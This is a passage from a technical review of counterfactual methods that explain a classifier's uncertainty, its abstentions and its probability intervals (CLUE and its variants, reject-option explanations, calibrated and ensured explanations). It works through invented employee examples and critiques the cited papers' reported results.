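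They repeated the comparison, this time measuring how close the counterfactuals were to the data instead of to the original input. Their text says that CLUE performs best in 8 of the 10 tasks, but in their table it has the best score in 6. All three methods tie on one COMPAS task, and U-FIDO scores best on both LSAT tasks and one of the wine tasks.

The test may also favour methods that use a generative model, because the artificial data come from one. Antorán and colleagues reply that such models are flexible enough to give little advantage, and they also ran a check on real data. On MNIST, CLUE lowered the entropy by 0.63 on average and the gradient step lowered it by 0.60, but CLUE's images lay much closer to a real training image (a distance of 4.4, against 6.9). On LSAT, the order from the artificial test reversed, with CLUE removing slightly more uncertainty than U-FIDO and staying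 slightly closer to the training data. Antorán and colleagues conclude that the check confirms the artificial test. It does for images, but for small tables the better method seems to depend on the measure.

### When the VAE is too weak

The quality of CLUE's explanations is limited by its VAE. If the latent space is too small, the VAE can't reproduce unusual features, so it redraws an odd digit as a more typical one. Antorán and colleagues found that encoding and decoding uncertain digits with such a VAE lowered their entropy considerably, before any search.

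The classifier is more certain about the resulting counterfactual than about the original, but much of the difference between the two images is detail the VAE failed to copy, whether or not that detail affected the classifier's uncertainty. Suppose the classifier is uncertain about a 7 that has an ambiguous top and a decorative crossbar, and the crossbar makes no difference to the classifier. A weak VAE may drop the crossbar, and the explanation will then highlight it. With larger VAEs, the reconstructions kept more of the original uncertainty, and the counterfactuals needed smaller changes to reach the same low entropy.

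Users can check for this by encoding and decoding the input without searching for a counterfactual, then looking at the classifier's uncertainty about the result. If the uncertainty has already dropped, the explanation partly describes the VAE. Antorán and colleagues point out that a VAE needs no labels, so developers can train a strong one on unlabelled data even when the classifier's training set is small.

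### Several answers, and answers for groups

A single counterfactual can miss factors that matter, as in Russell's law-school example. Antorán and colleagues give another example from COMPAS, a dataset of criminal defendants. Their model is uncertain about an African-American woman over 45 with a felony charge and one prior conviction. It becomes certain if the charge is a misdemeanour and she has no prior conviction, or if she is instead a man aged between 25 and 45 with the same charge and record.

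To find such alternatives, Antorán and colleagues added a little random noise to the starting point in latent space and ran the search again. Ley, Bhatt and Weller (2021), in *Diverse, Global and Amortised Counterfactual Explanations for Uncertainty Estimates*, consider this incomplete because the repeated searches may all end in the same small region or, with no limit on distance, far from the original. Their first remedy, δ-CLUE, starts from random points within a distance δ of the original in latent space. If a step leads outside this region, δ-CLUE moves the point back to the boundary. It keeps only results whose uncertainty is below a threshold.

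The δ-CLUE paper tested the method on the eight most uncertain digits in the MNIST test set, with 100 searches for each. A larger δ gave results with lower uncertainty and from more digit classes, but they differed more from the original. Counting the results in each class gives a rough picture of which classes the original could belong to. However, many of the 100 results were near-duplicates, and some classes were missing. For one digit, the searches gave good results in the most common classes, 7 and 9, but produced no 1, 3 or 6.

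The second method, ∇-CLUE ("diverse CLUE"), runs a fixed number of searches together and favours sets of counterfactuals that differ from one another. It minimises the average of the searches' usual totals, minus λD times a diversity score. The main score is the determinant of a matrix whose entries are 1/(1 + d), where d is the distance between two of the counterfactuals. For two counterfactuals, this is 1 − 1/(1 + d)², which is 0 if they are identical, 0.75 at a distance of 1 and close to 1 if they are far apart. With ten counterfactuals per input, raising λD improved almost every other measure of diversity, and the average uncertainty rose only a little. So ∇-CLUE needs fewer searches than δ-CLUE to produce the same variety.

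Both methods still run a new search for every input. GLAM-CLUE ("global amortised CLUE") instead learns one shift in latent space for a whole group of inputs, such as all the 4s that the classifier is uncertain about. During training, it looks for a short shift that moves these 4s close to ones the classifier is confident about. To explain a new 4 from the uncertain group, the program encodes it, adds the shift and decodes the result.

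Ley and colleagues measured 0.024 seconds per MNIST explanation for GLAM-CLUE and 4.68 seconds for CLUE, almost 200 times as long. Training the shift took another 17.6 seconds, but even with that included, GLAM-CLUE takes less time in total from the fourth explanation onward. The better versions of GLAM-CLUE take longer to prepare, though, because they learn from CLUEs that must first be computed for the uncertain 4s in the training data.

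The shift's results were about as good as CLUE's, judged by a combination of uncertainty and distance. Simpler shortcuts, such as moving to the nearest confident training example, also reached low uncertainty but changed the image far more. After the shift, the classifier predicted 4 for 98% of the uncertain 4s, compared with 87% after CLUE. That comparison is a little unfair to CLUE, because it aims for certainty in any class, while the shift aims for confident 4s.

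In practice, nobody knows the true class of an uncertain image, so Ley and colleagues suggest applying the shift for each likely class and keeping the best result. GLAM-CLUE also applies the same shift to a 4 that is uncertain because its top is nearly closed and to one that is uncertain because a stroke is missing. It therefore suits a developer who wants to know what generally makes the model unsure about 4s more than a user with one puzzling case. None of the extensions has been tested with people, so the only user study of this family of methods is Antorán and colleagues' study of the original CLUE.

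### Newer image generators

MNIST digits are small and simple, and VAEs tend to produce blurry pictures of anything more complicated. Distance between images is also hard to measure. Ley and colleagues found that a digit shifted by as little as five pixels counts as very different from the original, although a reader would see the same digit. Later work has tried stronger generators and better ways to measure similarity.

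Le Coz, Herbin and Adjed (2024), in *Explaining an image classifier with a generative model conditioned by uncertainty*, replace the search with a generator that takes the desired confidence (the highest class probability) as an input. Its other inputs are a class and a list of random numbers. The generator is part of a generative adversarial network (GAN) and learns to produce images that a second network can't distinguish from real ones. Keeping the random numbers fixed and lowering the confidence from 1 to 0.7 shows what would make the same digit harder to classify. On MNIST digits with added blur and noise, the main sources of uncertainty were shape, blur and noise.

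A generator like this could in principle be used to explain why a classifier's confidence on an image is 95% and not 70%, but so far it does this only loosely. When Le Coz and colleagues ran the classifier on the generated digits, its confidence often differed a lot from the confidence they had requested. The training doesn't force the two to agree, and Le Coz and colleagues propose an extra term that would. A GAN also has no encoder, so explaining a real photograph would first require finding random input numbers from which the generator reproduces it.

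Pohland and Tomlin's latent search is closer to CLUE. CLUE came several years earlier, although they call their work the first, to their knowledge, to use counterfactual images to explain low confidence. Their work adds larger images and known causes of uncertainty, since they degraded most of the pictures themselves. Their latent search also uses the similarity between the two images' latent numbers instead of pixel distance. On the speed-limit signs, it succeeded every time and had an FID of 8.5, compared with 83.6 for the pixel search. The counterfactuals usually fixed the actual problem. They removed noise, darkened overexposed pictures, and replaced the 2 with a familiar digit on 20 km/h signs, which the classifier had never seen.

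One of Pohland and Tomlin's methods only encodes and decodes the image with an autoencoder. This raised the score enough for 75% of the signs and 89% of the pictures in a second dataset of simulated lunar terrain. In CLUE, a drop in uncertainty from reconstruction alone is a warning sign. It makes more sense here because Pohland and Tomlin's score multiplies the highest class probability by an estimate of how familiar the image is. That estimate depends on how badly the same autoencoder reconstructs the image, so the autoencoder's failures are part of what they want to explain.

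They also gave the images to Llama 3.2, a language model that can process images, and asked why the score was low. For the lunar images, it named the right cause in 19% of cases from the original alone and in 35 to 37% with a counterfactual beside it. After fine-tuning on examples, it reached 98% without any counterfactual. The gain that counterfactuals gave Llama without fine-tuning may not carry over to human readers.

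*Probing Network Decisions* (2025) targets correctness instead of confidence. A small extra network, the prober, learns to predict whether the classifier's answer is right, using the classifier's internal values. The method then edits the image until the prober predicts a correct answer. This could help where the classifier's own scores are badly calibrated, provided the prober is more reliable than those scores.

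Diffusion models have become the standard generator for ordinary counterfactuals, which change the predicted class, according to *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026). A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images, and it creates a new image by starting from noise and removing it in many small steps. Adjusting each step with the classifier's gradient moves the image towards the target class. *FiRe* (2026) traces this approach to a method called DiME. A faster successor, FastDiME, estimates the clean image from a noisy one in a single step, so that the classifier has a clean image to work on.

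These methods steer towards a class, but confidence is a continuous number. The closest work in this respect is *Diffusion Counterfactuals for Image Regressors*, in which Ha and Bender (2025) generate counterfactuals for models that output a number instead of a class. They found that which features change depends on where the predicted value lies in its range. Steering with the gradient of the entropy instead of the class probability would give a diffusion version of CLUE. Some diffusion models can also act as classifiers. *Conditional Diffusion Models are Medical Image Classifiers that Provide Explainability and Uncertainty* (2025) presents models that produce class counterfactuals of skin lesions and chest X-rays and also estimate their own uncertainty. These counterfactuals show the lesion or lung as healthy or diseased, but they do not explain the uncertainty estimate.

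### Doing without a generative model

A generator takes extra work to build and maintain, and its faults end up in the explanations. In *Generating Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations By Implicit Minimisation of Epistemic and Aleatoric Uncertainties*, Schut, Key and colleagues (2021) use the classifier's uncertainty instead of a generator to keep the images plausible. They look for an ordinary counterfactual, such as the change that would turn a 4 into a 9. They want it to be realistic, which they link to low epistemic uncertainty because that uncertainty tends to be low near the training data, and unambiguous, which they link to low aleatoric uncertainty.

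Their classifier is an ensemble, a set of separately trained networks whose class probabilities they average. A change that exploits a quirk of one network often doesn't affect the others. If it raises the probability of a 9 to 0.99 in one of five networks and the other four stay at 0.2, the average is only 0.36.

Schut and colleagues show that the objective does not need a separate term for uncertainty. The loss for the target class is zero when the average probability of that class is 1. All the other classes then have a probability of 0, so the entropy is also zero. The search therefore only has to raise the probability of the target class, as long as it continues well past the decision boundary. With two classes, raising the target's probability from 0.05 to 0.5 increases the entropy from 0.29 bits to 1 bit, and the entropy returns to 0.29 bits only when the probability reaches 0.95.

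At each step, the algorithm finds the pixel whose change would most reduce the ensemble's average loss and alters it by a fixed amount. It limits how many times it can alter the same pixel and stops when the average probability reaches a chosen level. This keeps the number of altered pixels small without a separate penalty for distance.

Schut and colleagues measured realism with a score called IM1, which compares how well two autoencoders reconstruct the counterfactual, one trained on the target class and the other on the original class. A score below 1 means that the counterfactual looks more like the target class. On MNIST, their method averaged 0.98, only just below 1, and a rival method that uses an autoencoder averaged 1.12. On tabular breast-cancer data, the scores were 0.89 and 2.81, but their method's changes to the data were about twice as large as the rival's.

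Averaging over networks may not be enough to prevent meaningless changes. Antorán and colleagues averaged over 300 sets of weights, but the gradient step still produced a noisy image with low entropy. Schut and colleagues also trained their networks on adversarial examples, which made the counterfactuals more realistic but spread the changes over more pixels. Adding networks helped up to about ten. The strokes in their digits are still rougher than real handwriting because a pixel-by-pixel search does not make neighbouring pixels change together.

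Uncertainty can also be used to filter counterfactuals from any method. *Robust Explanations Through Uncertainty Decomposition* (2025) rejects a counterfactual if the classifier's epistemic uncertainty about the original image is above a threshold. For the MNIST test image with the highest epistemic uncertainty, the counterfactual gave no useful information, whatever class the model had predicted.

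## How are they made for systems that abstain or give a probability interval?

A classifier with a reject option declines to predict when its certainty is below a threshold, and usually passes the case to a person. *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* (Artelt, Visser and Hammer, 2022) gives the example of a mail filter that removes messages it classifies as malicious with high certainty, delivers those it classifies as harmless with high certainty, and leaves the rest for a person to check.

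A function r(x) measures the certainty of the prediction for an input x. The system makes a prediction when r(x) reaches a threshold θ and abstains otherwise. Someone who gets no prediction will probably ask what would have let the system make one.

Suppose the invented personnel model abstains unless one class has a probability of at least 0.80, which is a margin of 60%. An employee with a daily rate of 522 dollars and ten hours of overtime has a 0.70 probability of leaving, so the model abstains. If her daily rate were 387 dollars, the probability would be 0.80 and the model would predict that she leaves.

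Le and colleagues' search would find the same row if its threshold were set at 60%. But their search must keep the predicted class, and a system that has abstained has not predicted one. A daily rate of about 1,080 dollars, at which the system would predict that she stays, would also answer the question, but it is a much larger change (558 dollars, against 135).

### Certainty from conformal prediction

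The class probability is the simplest choice for r(x), but it may be badly calibrated. Conformal prediction instead compares a new case with a calibration set of cases that have known classes and were not used in training. It uses a non-conformity score, which measures how badly a label fits a case. Artelt and colleagues take the highest probability among the other classes and subtract the label's probability. For an employee given a 0.85 probability of leaving, the score is 0.15 − 0.85 = −0.70 if she left and 0.85 − 0.15 = 0.70 if she stayed.

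Suppose nine past employees have scores of −0.90, −0.80, −0.70, −0.60, −0.50, −0.30, −0.10, 0.20 and 0.60. The method tries both labels on the new employee:

| Label | Non-conformity score | Past scores at least as high | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| leave | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 | 4 | (4 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.5 |
| stay | 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40 | 1 | (1 + 1)/(9 + 1) = 0.2 |

The added 1s count the new employee. (Artelt and colleagues print the formula without the 1 in the numerator, which would give 0.4 and 0.1.) A low p-value means the label fits this case worse than the true labels fit most past cases. The largest p-value, here 0.5, is the credibility of the prediction, which Artelt and colleagues use as r(x). If the threshold is 0.7, the system abstains because 0.5 is below it.

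They describe credibility as how well the training set supports the prediction. That seems to overstate what credibility measures with this non-conformity score. The best label's score is always the negative of the margin of confidence, so credibility depends only on the margin and never falls as the margin rises. In the example, credibility reaches 0.7 exactly when the margin reaches 60%, so the conformal rule rejects the same employees as the simple rule on probabilities. The calibration set gives the threshold a statistical meaning, but an employee unlike anyone on record still gets high credibility if the classifier is confident about her.

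Another rule keeps every label whose p-value is above a chosen level ε and predicts only if exactly one label is left. For this employee, both labels remain at ε = 0.1, only "leave" remains at 0.3, and neither remains at 0.6. *Classification with Reject Option* (2025) treats two kinds of rejection separately, those where both labels are too plausible to rule out and those where neither is plausible enough. A threshold on credibility leads to only the second kind.

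Conformal prediction guarantees that the set contains the true label with probability 1 − ε, but this guarantee covers all cases, including those the system rejects. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sets miss the true label and that 400 sets contain both labels. A set with both labels can't be wrong, so all 50 errors fall among the other 600 cases, which is an error rate of 8.3% rather than 5%. For this reason, *Classification with Reject Option* calculates the error rate of the one-label predictions separately.

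### Counterfactuals for prototype classifiers

*Explaining Reject Options of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers* (Artelt, Brinkrolf and colleagues, 2022) proposes explaining a rejection by the nearest input that the system would have accepted. The method finds this input x' by minimising its L1 distance from the rejected input x, ‖x − x'‖₁, subject to the condition for acceptance, r(x') ≥ θ. The classifiers use learning vector quantization (LVQ), which represents each class by one or more prototypes and gives a case the class of the nearest one.

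They consider three certainty measures. In the formulas, d₊ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype p₊, and d₋ is the squared distance to the nearest prototype of a different class, p₋.

| Measure | Definition |
|---|---|
| Relative similarity | (d₋ − d₊)/(d₋ + d₊) |
| Distance to the decision boundary | \|d₊ − d₋\| / (2‖p₊ − p₋‖²) |
| Probability | highest class probability, combined from a separate classifier for each pair of classes |

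If the squared distances d₊ and d₋ are 2 and 6, the relative similarity is 0.5. For a case far from both prototypes, with squared distances of 100 and 104, it is only 0.02. The boundary distance is the same for both cases because the difference is 4 each time. A system that uses relative similarity therefore also rejects cases unlike any in its training data, and a counterfactual can show which features make them unusual. Artelt and colleagues give the example of a cancer test that abstains because a patient's combination of blood values is very rare.

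The search is efficient for relative similarity and boundary distance. For relative similarity, r(x') ≥ θ can be rewritten as (1 + θ)d₊ ≤ (1 − θ)d₋. The squared terms don't cancel, and the acceptable rows around a prototype form a convex region, which has no dents or separate pockets where a search could get stuck. A standard solver finds the nearest such row for each prototype, and the program keeps the best result. For the boundary distance, the squared terms cancel, so the problems are linear and even faster to solve. The condition for the probability measure isn't convex, so Artelt and colleagues offer a convex approximation whose answers are always valid but may not be the nearest.

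All three of the 2022 papers on rejection by Artelt, Hammer and their colleagues use the same four datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Cases | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wine | identify the grower | 178 | 13 |
| Breast cancer | benign or malignant | 569 | 30 |
| Flip | detect liver fibrosis | 118 | 12 |
| t21 | detect chromosomal abnormalities in pregnancy | over 50,000 | 18 |

On the breast-cancer data, the LVQ method changed an average of 4.2 features with the boundary distance and 12.7 with relative similarity. A general-purpose solver changed about 27 in both cases. With the probability measure, the LVQ method changed 26 of the 30 features, which is too many for a simple explanation. With the same measure on t21, taking the nearest accepted training case changed fewer features than the LVQ method did (11.0, against 12.6), although Artelt and colleagues say their algorithm gave the sparsest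 counterfactuals for this measure too.

They also tested whether the counterfactuals identify the cause of a rejection. They added random noise to 30% of the features and selected the cases that the system had accepted before but now rejected. They then measured recall, the share of the noisy features that the counterfactual changed. Recall was at least 0.96 with relative similarity, but between 0.45 and 0.72 with the boundary distance. The general-purpose solver and the nearest training case both scored 1.0, but they change nearly every feature, so recall is informative only alongside the number of changes.

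### Explaining any reject option

The LVQ algorithms don't work for other classifiers, but the method in *Model Agnostic Local Explanations of Reject* only needs to query the system. It generates many inputs close to the rejected case, records whether the system rejects each one, and fits a small decision tree to the results. The explanation is either a list of the features that matter most in the tree or a counterfactual, which is the smallest change to the input that makes the tree predict "accept".

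Artelt and colleagues tested this with three kinds of classifier and the credibility rule. The tree usually classified the original case as one to reject, but on the flip data it did so for only 31% of cases with one classifier and 50% with another. Most counterfactuals changed about one feature. For one combination of classifier and dataset, the average was 0.52 features, so about half of the explanations must have changed nothing.

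In the noise test, the counterfactuals identified between 4% and 50% of the noisy features, compared with 18% to 58% for the feature lists. Artelt and colleagues don't report how often the real system would have accepted the counterfactuals, and a user who makes the changes suggested by the tree could still get no answer.

### "Even if" explanations of a rejection

Artelt and Hammer (2022), in *Even if*, explain a rejection with semifactuals, changes after which the system would still abstain. They search for one by minimising a sum of penalties. The altered case's certainty must stay below the threshold but not fall below that of the original. The penalties also favour large changes, since "even if she had earned one dollar more" explains very little, and discourage changing more than a set number of features. To get several different explanations, they run the program again with a penalty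 for reusing features.

The employee with the daily rate of 522 dollars shows how the two forms of explanation differ:

| Explanation | Statement | Highest class probability |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | If her daily rate had been 387 dollars, the system would have answered. | 0.80 |
| Semifactual | Even if her daily rate had been 1,079 dollars, the system would still have abstained. | just under 0.80 |
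| Semifactual | Even if she had worked 13 hours of overtime, the system would still have abstained. | 0.79 |

Her manager can learn from the counterfactual what would stop the system abstaining, and from the semifactuals how much could change while it still abstained. A fairly small pay cut would be enough for the system to make a prediction, but it would still abstain even if her pay doubled. In the first semifactual, however, where she earns 1,079 dollars, the model gives "stay" a higher probability than "leave", so the doubt is no longer about the same prediction. The system would also abstain if she worked no overtime, but Artelt and Hammer's formula penalises that answer because the highest probability would fall to 0.66.

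Artelt and Hammer point out that semifactuals can help people by showing where effort would be wasted, but can also be used questionably to persuade people that nothing would change the outcome.

In the experiments, each semifactual changed about one feature, and the three semifactuals for each case almost never changed the same one. At least 89% were valid for most combinations of classifier and dataset, but with a naive Bayes classifier only 40% were valid on flip and 49% on t21. Recall of the noisy features was between 0.08 and 0.21. Artelt and Hammer count low recall as a success because a semifactual should point to features that don't matter. But an explanation that changes one of 30 features can include at most one of the nine noisy ones, so its recall would be low whichever feature it changed.

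None of the three papers tested the explanations on people. All three leave that to future user studies.

A semifactual covers only the change it describes, whereas an abductive explanation is a set of feature values that guarantees the outcome whatever the other features are. *Concisely Explaining the Doubt* (2026) looks for the smallest such set for linear models that abstain when the score lies between two thresholds. Suppose the personnel model uses only pay and overtime, and nobody works more than 13 hours of overtime. The daily rate of 522 dollars then guarantees that the system abstains. Ten hours of overtime does not, because the system would answer at a daily rate of 300 dollars.

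### Probability intervals from Venn-Abers calibration

Instead of abstaining, a system can give an interval for its probability. *Calibrated Explanations* (Löfström, Löfström and colleagues, 2023) obtains the interval from Venn-Abers calibration, a method related to conformal prediction. This method uses a calibration set to estimate how often cases with a given score belong to the positive class, requiring that the estimate never fall as the score rises. It makes the estimate twice for each new case, once treating the case as negative and once as positive. The two estimates are the ends of the interval.

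Suppose the method groups a new employee with nine past employees who had similar scores, seven of whom left. If it counts her as staying, 7 of 10 left, and if it counts her as leaving, 8 of 10 left, so the interval is 0.70 to 0.80. With only three similar employees, two of whom left, the interval would be 0.50 to 0.75. To reduce the interval to a single number, Löfström and colleagues use p = p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), where p₀ and p₁ are the lower and upper ends. This gives 0.73 for the first interval and 0.60 for the second.

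Calibrated explanations use the width of the interval as a measure of epistemic uncertainty. The interval narrows as the calibration data includes more past cases with similar scores, whether or not their features are similar. An employee with a very unusual record can therefore get a narrow interval if the model gives her a common score. Calibrating each group separately partly fixes this. Wide intervals then show that a group has too little data, according to the software's PyPI page, *calibrated explanations*.

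To explain a prediction, the method changes one feature at a time and recalculates the interval. For a numeric feature, it tries three typical values beyond a threshold and averages the results. One patient in a diabetes dataset had a probability of about 0.6 of being diabetic, and the explanation showed that a glucose value below 152.5 might be enough to change the prediction. Löfström and colleagues acknowledge that, because the result is an average over a range, it doesn't give the smallest change that would alter the prediction.

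They tested the method on 25 datasets, without human participants. Repeated runs with the same model gave practically identical explanations. When they resampled the training and calibration data, the weight of the most influential feature varied about as much as the model's probabilities, which they call fairly robust. But on the diabetes data the variance was 0.015 to 0.017, a standard deviation of about 0.12 or 0.13. Glucose had a weight of only 0.11 in their example, so a different training sample could easily have produced a very different weight.

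### Ranking alternatives by their uncertainty

Löfström, Löfström and Hallberg Szabadvary (2024), in *Ensured*, use the same intervals to look for changes that would make the model more certain. An ensured explanation is an alternative with a narrower interval than the original case. Since there can be dozens of alternatives, they rank them with the formula

rank = (1 − |w|)(1 − U) + |w| · (±P̂)

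where U is the width of the interval and P̂ is the probability of the predicted class. The user chooses a weight w between −1 and 1, and P̂ takes a minus sign if w is negative. Only w = 0 ranks purely by the width. Positive weights also favour alternatives that strengthen the prediction, and negative weights favour those that weaken it. Löfström and colleagues recommend 0.5.

Suppose the employee with the interval from 0.70 to 0.80 has two alternatives:

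| Alternative | Interval | U | P̂ | Rank at w = 0 | Rank at w = 0.5 | Rank at w = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less overtime | 0.68–0.72 | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.83 | 0.13 |
| Lower daily rate | 0.84–0.96 | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.01 |

At the recommended weight, the lower daily rate ranks first, although its interval is wider than the original. The same happened in one of Löfström and colleagues' examples, about house prices in California, where the top alternatives at w = 0.5 raised the probability a lot but made the model slightly less certain. A user who wants only ensured explanations has to filter out alternatives with wider intervals first. The formula also has no term for the size of the change, so a drastic alternative can outrank a small one.

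The clearest example in *Ensured* is a wine with a chloride level of 0.06. Lowering the level to below 0.04 narrowed the interval and made the predicted class more likely. This rule appeared in four of the ten top-ranked alternatives, three times combined with another change. With 100 calibration cases, a wine in the dataset had about 13 single-feature alternatives, of which about 5 were ensured. With 500 calibration cases, it had about 15, of which about 6 were ensured. *Ensured* reports no tests with people either.

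Four years before *Ensured*, CLUE showed which changes to the features might reduce a prediction's uncertainty. Löfström and colleagues write in *Ensured* that, to their knowledge, no existing method does this, although their own 2023 paper cites CLUE. *Ensured* adds a method for tabular data that needs no generative model and reports a calibrated interval for every alternative.

The *Ensured Explanations Playbook*, part of the documentation for the Calibrated Explanations software, advises users to proceed with confidence if a case has many ensured alternatives and to defer to an expert if it has none. This advice can mislead if "ensured" means what it does in the 2024 paper. A case with an unusually wide interval will have many ensured alternatives, because almost any change narrows the interval, and a case with the narrowest possible interval will have none. The width of the original interval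 is a better guide to when to defer.

Other recent work uses conformal prediction to choose among ordinary counterfactuals. *CONFEX* (2025) generates counterfactuals that take uncertainty into account and come with conformal guarantees. In *Individualised Counterfactual Examples Using Conformal Prediction Intervals*, Adams, Reinert and colleagues (2025) consider a person who already knows some of the data and asks an organisation for a counterfactual. They want to choose the one from which that person would learn most about the classifier, and measure how informative each one is by the inverse of the width of a conformal interval.

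## What do these explanations reveal about a model's uncertainty, and what do they miss?

A valid confidence counterfactual shows how much one specific change to the input moves the model's confidence score. For the invented employee, changing the daily rate from $300 to $522 lowers the margin of confidence from 70% to 40%, and anyone with access to the model can check this by running it on the altered row.

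That doesn't show whether 70% was a sensible score, or whether a raise would make the employee more likely to stay. It also doesn't show that pay is the only thing that matters, since 5.9 fewer hours of overtime would have lowered the score just as much.

The counterfactual also doesn't identify the kind of uncertainty behind the score, and a developer needs to know that before trying to reduce it.

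### Splitting the uncertainty in two

Comparing several models is a common way to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty, although some methods estimate both with a single model. Sokol and colleagues give the standard formulas, where h₁ to h_z are the class probabilities from z models and H is entropy:

- total uncertainty = H(average of the hᵢ)
- aleatoric uncertainty = average of the H(hᵢ)
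- epistemic uncertainty = total − aleatoric

The difference in the last line is the mutual information between the class and the choice of model. It measures how many bits, on average, one would learn about the class by finding out which model is right, and it is zero if all the models agree.

Suppose two models estimate the probability that a clerk and a driver will leave. Both give the clerk 0.5, but one gives the driver 0.95 and the other 0.05. The average is 0.5 for both people, so the total uncertainty is 1 bit and the margin of confidence is 0%. But a prediction of 0.95 or 0.05 has an entropy of only 0.29 bits, so the other 0.71 bits of the driver's uncertainty come from the disagreement between the models.

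The clerk's case needs a new feature, such as a survey answer on job satisfaction, and the driver's needs more records of drivers. However, Sokol and colleagues point out that adding a feature often raises epistemic uncertainty, because a model with more features needs more data.

Now suppose that a daily rate 100 dollars lower would raise the average probability of leaving to 0.80 for both employees:

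| Employee | Probabilities from the two models | Total (bits) | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk, actual pay | 0.50 and 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Clerk, 100 dollars less | 0.80 and 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.00 |
| Driver, actual pay | 0.95 and 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Driver, 100 dollars less | 0.95 and 0.65 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.11 |

The same counterfactual holds in both cases: "If the daily rate had been 100 dollars lower, the uncertainty would have been 0.72 bits instead of 1." A manager who reads it can't tell whether to pay for a survey or for more records.

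The driver's aleatoric uncertainty also more than doubles while the total uncertainty falls. Sokol and colleagues write that raising the probability of the desired class lowers the total uncertainty and hence both of its parts. Both parts do vanish as the probability approaches 1, but one of them can rise along the way.

A search could target epistemic uncertainty alone, but its result would need careful interpretation too. The driver's epistemic uncertainty would also fall to zero if both models gave 0.5, because their predictions would match. The total uncertainty would still be 1 bit.

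The split also depends on which models the developer considers. Sokol and colleagues show one set of points with a new case far from all of them. Linear models classify the new case as positive with fairly high certainty. Quadratic models, which can bend the boundary in more ways, don't clearly favor either class. Since the data are the same, the linear models' low epistemic uncertainty comes from the assumption that the boundary is straight.

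### When the score itself is wrong

A counterfactual explanation is as easy to produce for a badly calibrated score as for a well-calibrated one. Temperature scaling, a common correction for overconfidence, divides the sum behind the probability by a constant, the temperature, which developers choose using data held out from training. For the employee with the daily rate of 300 dollars, the sum is 1.735. A temperature of 2 halves it to about 0.87, which lowers her probability of leaving from 0.85 to 0.70 and the margin from 70% to 41%. All predictions stay the same because halving the sum doesn't change its sign.

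| | Original model | After halving the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Margin at her actual daily rate of 300 | 70% | 41% |
| Margin at a daily rate of 522 | 40% | 21% |
| Raise that brings the margin to 40% | 222 dollars | 10 dollars |
| Raise that changes the prediction | 434 dollars | 434 dollars |

After the correction, the score is already about 40%, so nobody would ask "why 70% and not 40%?" If about 70% of employees like her leave, the corrected model is better, and the original answer described an artefact of the first model's overconfidence. The manager could not have learned this from the original explanation or from the smooth graph of the model's confidence against her pay.

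The last row of the table shows that the prediction flips at the same point before and after the correction. Ordinary counterfactuals, which explain the prediction, therefore remain valid despite a calibration error of this kind. Explanations of the confidence do not, so it is worth checking the calibration before generating them. The order of the employees by confidence also stays the same, so "the model is surer about her than about him" would still be true.

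### Higher confidence, farther from the data

The search can also go wrong when the manager asks why the confidence is not higher, for example why it is 70% and not 90%. A margin of 90% means a probability of 0.95, so the weighted sum has to rise by 1.21. At a weight of −0.004 per dollar, that takes a pay cut of 302 dollars a day. Working 8.1 more hours of overtime would have the same effect, but the pay cut is a much smaller change on the MAD scale (0.86, against 2.69). The program therefore reports that the confidence would have been 90% if the employee's pay had been about −2 dollars a day, which means that she would have paid the company. For a margin of 99%, the reported pay would be −590 dollars a day.

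The problem arises because the linear model becomes more certain farther from the decision boundary. Counterfactuals that lower confidence are less prone to it, since they lie between the case and the boundary. Those that raise confidence can lie any distance beyond the case.

Keeping each feature within its observed range helps only partly. If the lowest daily rate on record is 100 dollars, the search returns that rate with 12.7 hours of overtime. Both values occur in the records, but perhaps no employee has had both.

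An ensemble of linear models may also fail to flag an impossible input. Suppose two models agree on the employee's probability of leaving at a daily rate of 300 dollars, but their weights on the daily rate are −0.003 and −0.005. At −590 dollars, they give probabilities of 0.988 and 0.998. A daily rate cannot be negative, yet the two predictions are so similar that the epistemic uncertainty is close to zero.

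Sokol and colleagues illustrate a remedy that changes the model by adding a "background" class to a linear classifier to account for where the training data lie. The best path to certainty then bends towards the data, whereas in a standard linear model it runs straight away from the decision boundary. Generative methods such as CLUE restrict the search for counterfactuals instead of changing the model.

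### Uncertainty as a foundation for explanations

Sokol and colleagues go further and propose building counterfactual explanations on uncertainty from the start. Researchers have compiled a long list of properties that a good counterfactual should have, and methods usually pursue each one with its own rule of thumb. Sokol and colleagues restate most of them in terms of the entropy split:

| Property | Usual meaning | Restated as |
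|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | the changed case could be real | low epistemic uncertainty at that point |
| Connectedness | real cases of the same class lie nearby | low epistemic uncertainty in the whole neighbourhood |
| Discriminativeness | the changed case clearly belongs to its new class | low aleatoric uncertainty |
| Robustness | the explanation survives retraining | low total uncertainty in the neighbourhood |

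The scheme does not cover closeness to the original case or a small number of changed features, because these concern distance. Sokol and colleagues therefore built two versions of their method, one using only uncertainty and one adding a distance penalty. The search raises the probability of the target class and lowers the epistemic uncertainty around the current point. Once that probability reaches 0.5, the search also lowers the aleatoric uncertainty.

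Sokol and colleagues tested both versions on nine tabular datasets, using ensembles of 20 small neural networks, against four earlier methods that included CLUE. The uncertainty-only version produced the counterfactuals classified most confidently in the target class, but they were far from the original cases. Adding distance brought them closer and made them more consistent for similar cases, but somewhat reduced confidence in the target class. Sokol and colleagues call this version highly competitive.

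The experiments support the method more than the theory. Plausibility is usually scored by the distance to the nearest known record, so a method can score well partly because it uses distance. Definitions based on epistemic uncertainty scored slightly better on discriminativeness than those based on aleatoric uncertainty, although the theory ties discriminativeness to aleatoric uncertainty. Sokol and colleagues consider the discriminativeness score deficient, which may explain the result but also means that the score can't confirm the theory. They also removed all non-continuous features, so the experiments don't test the categorical features that make tabular search difficult.

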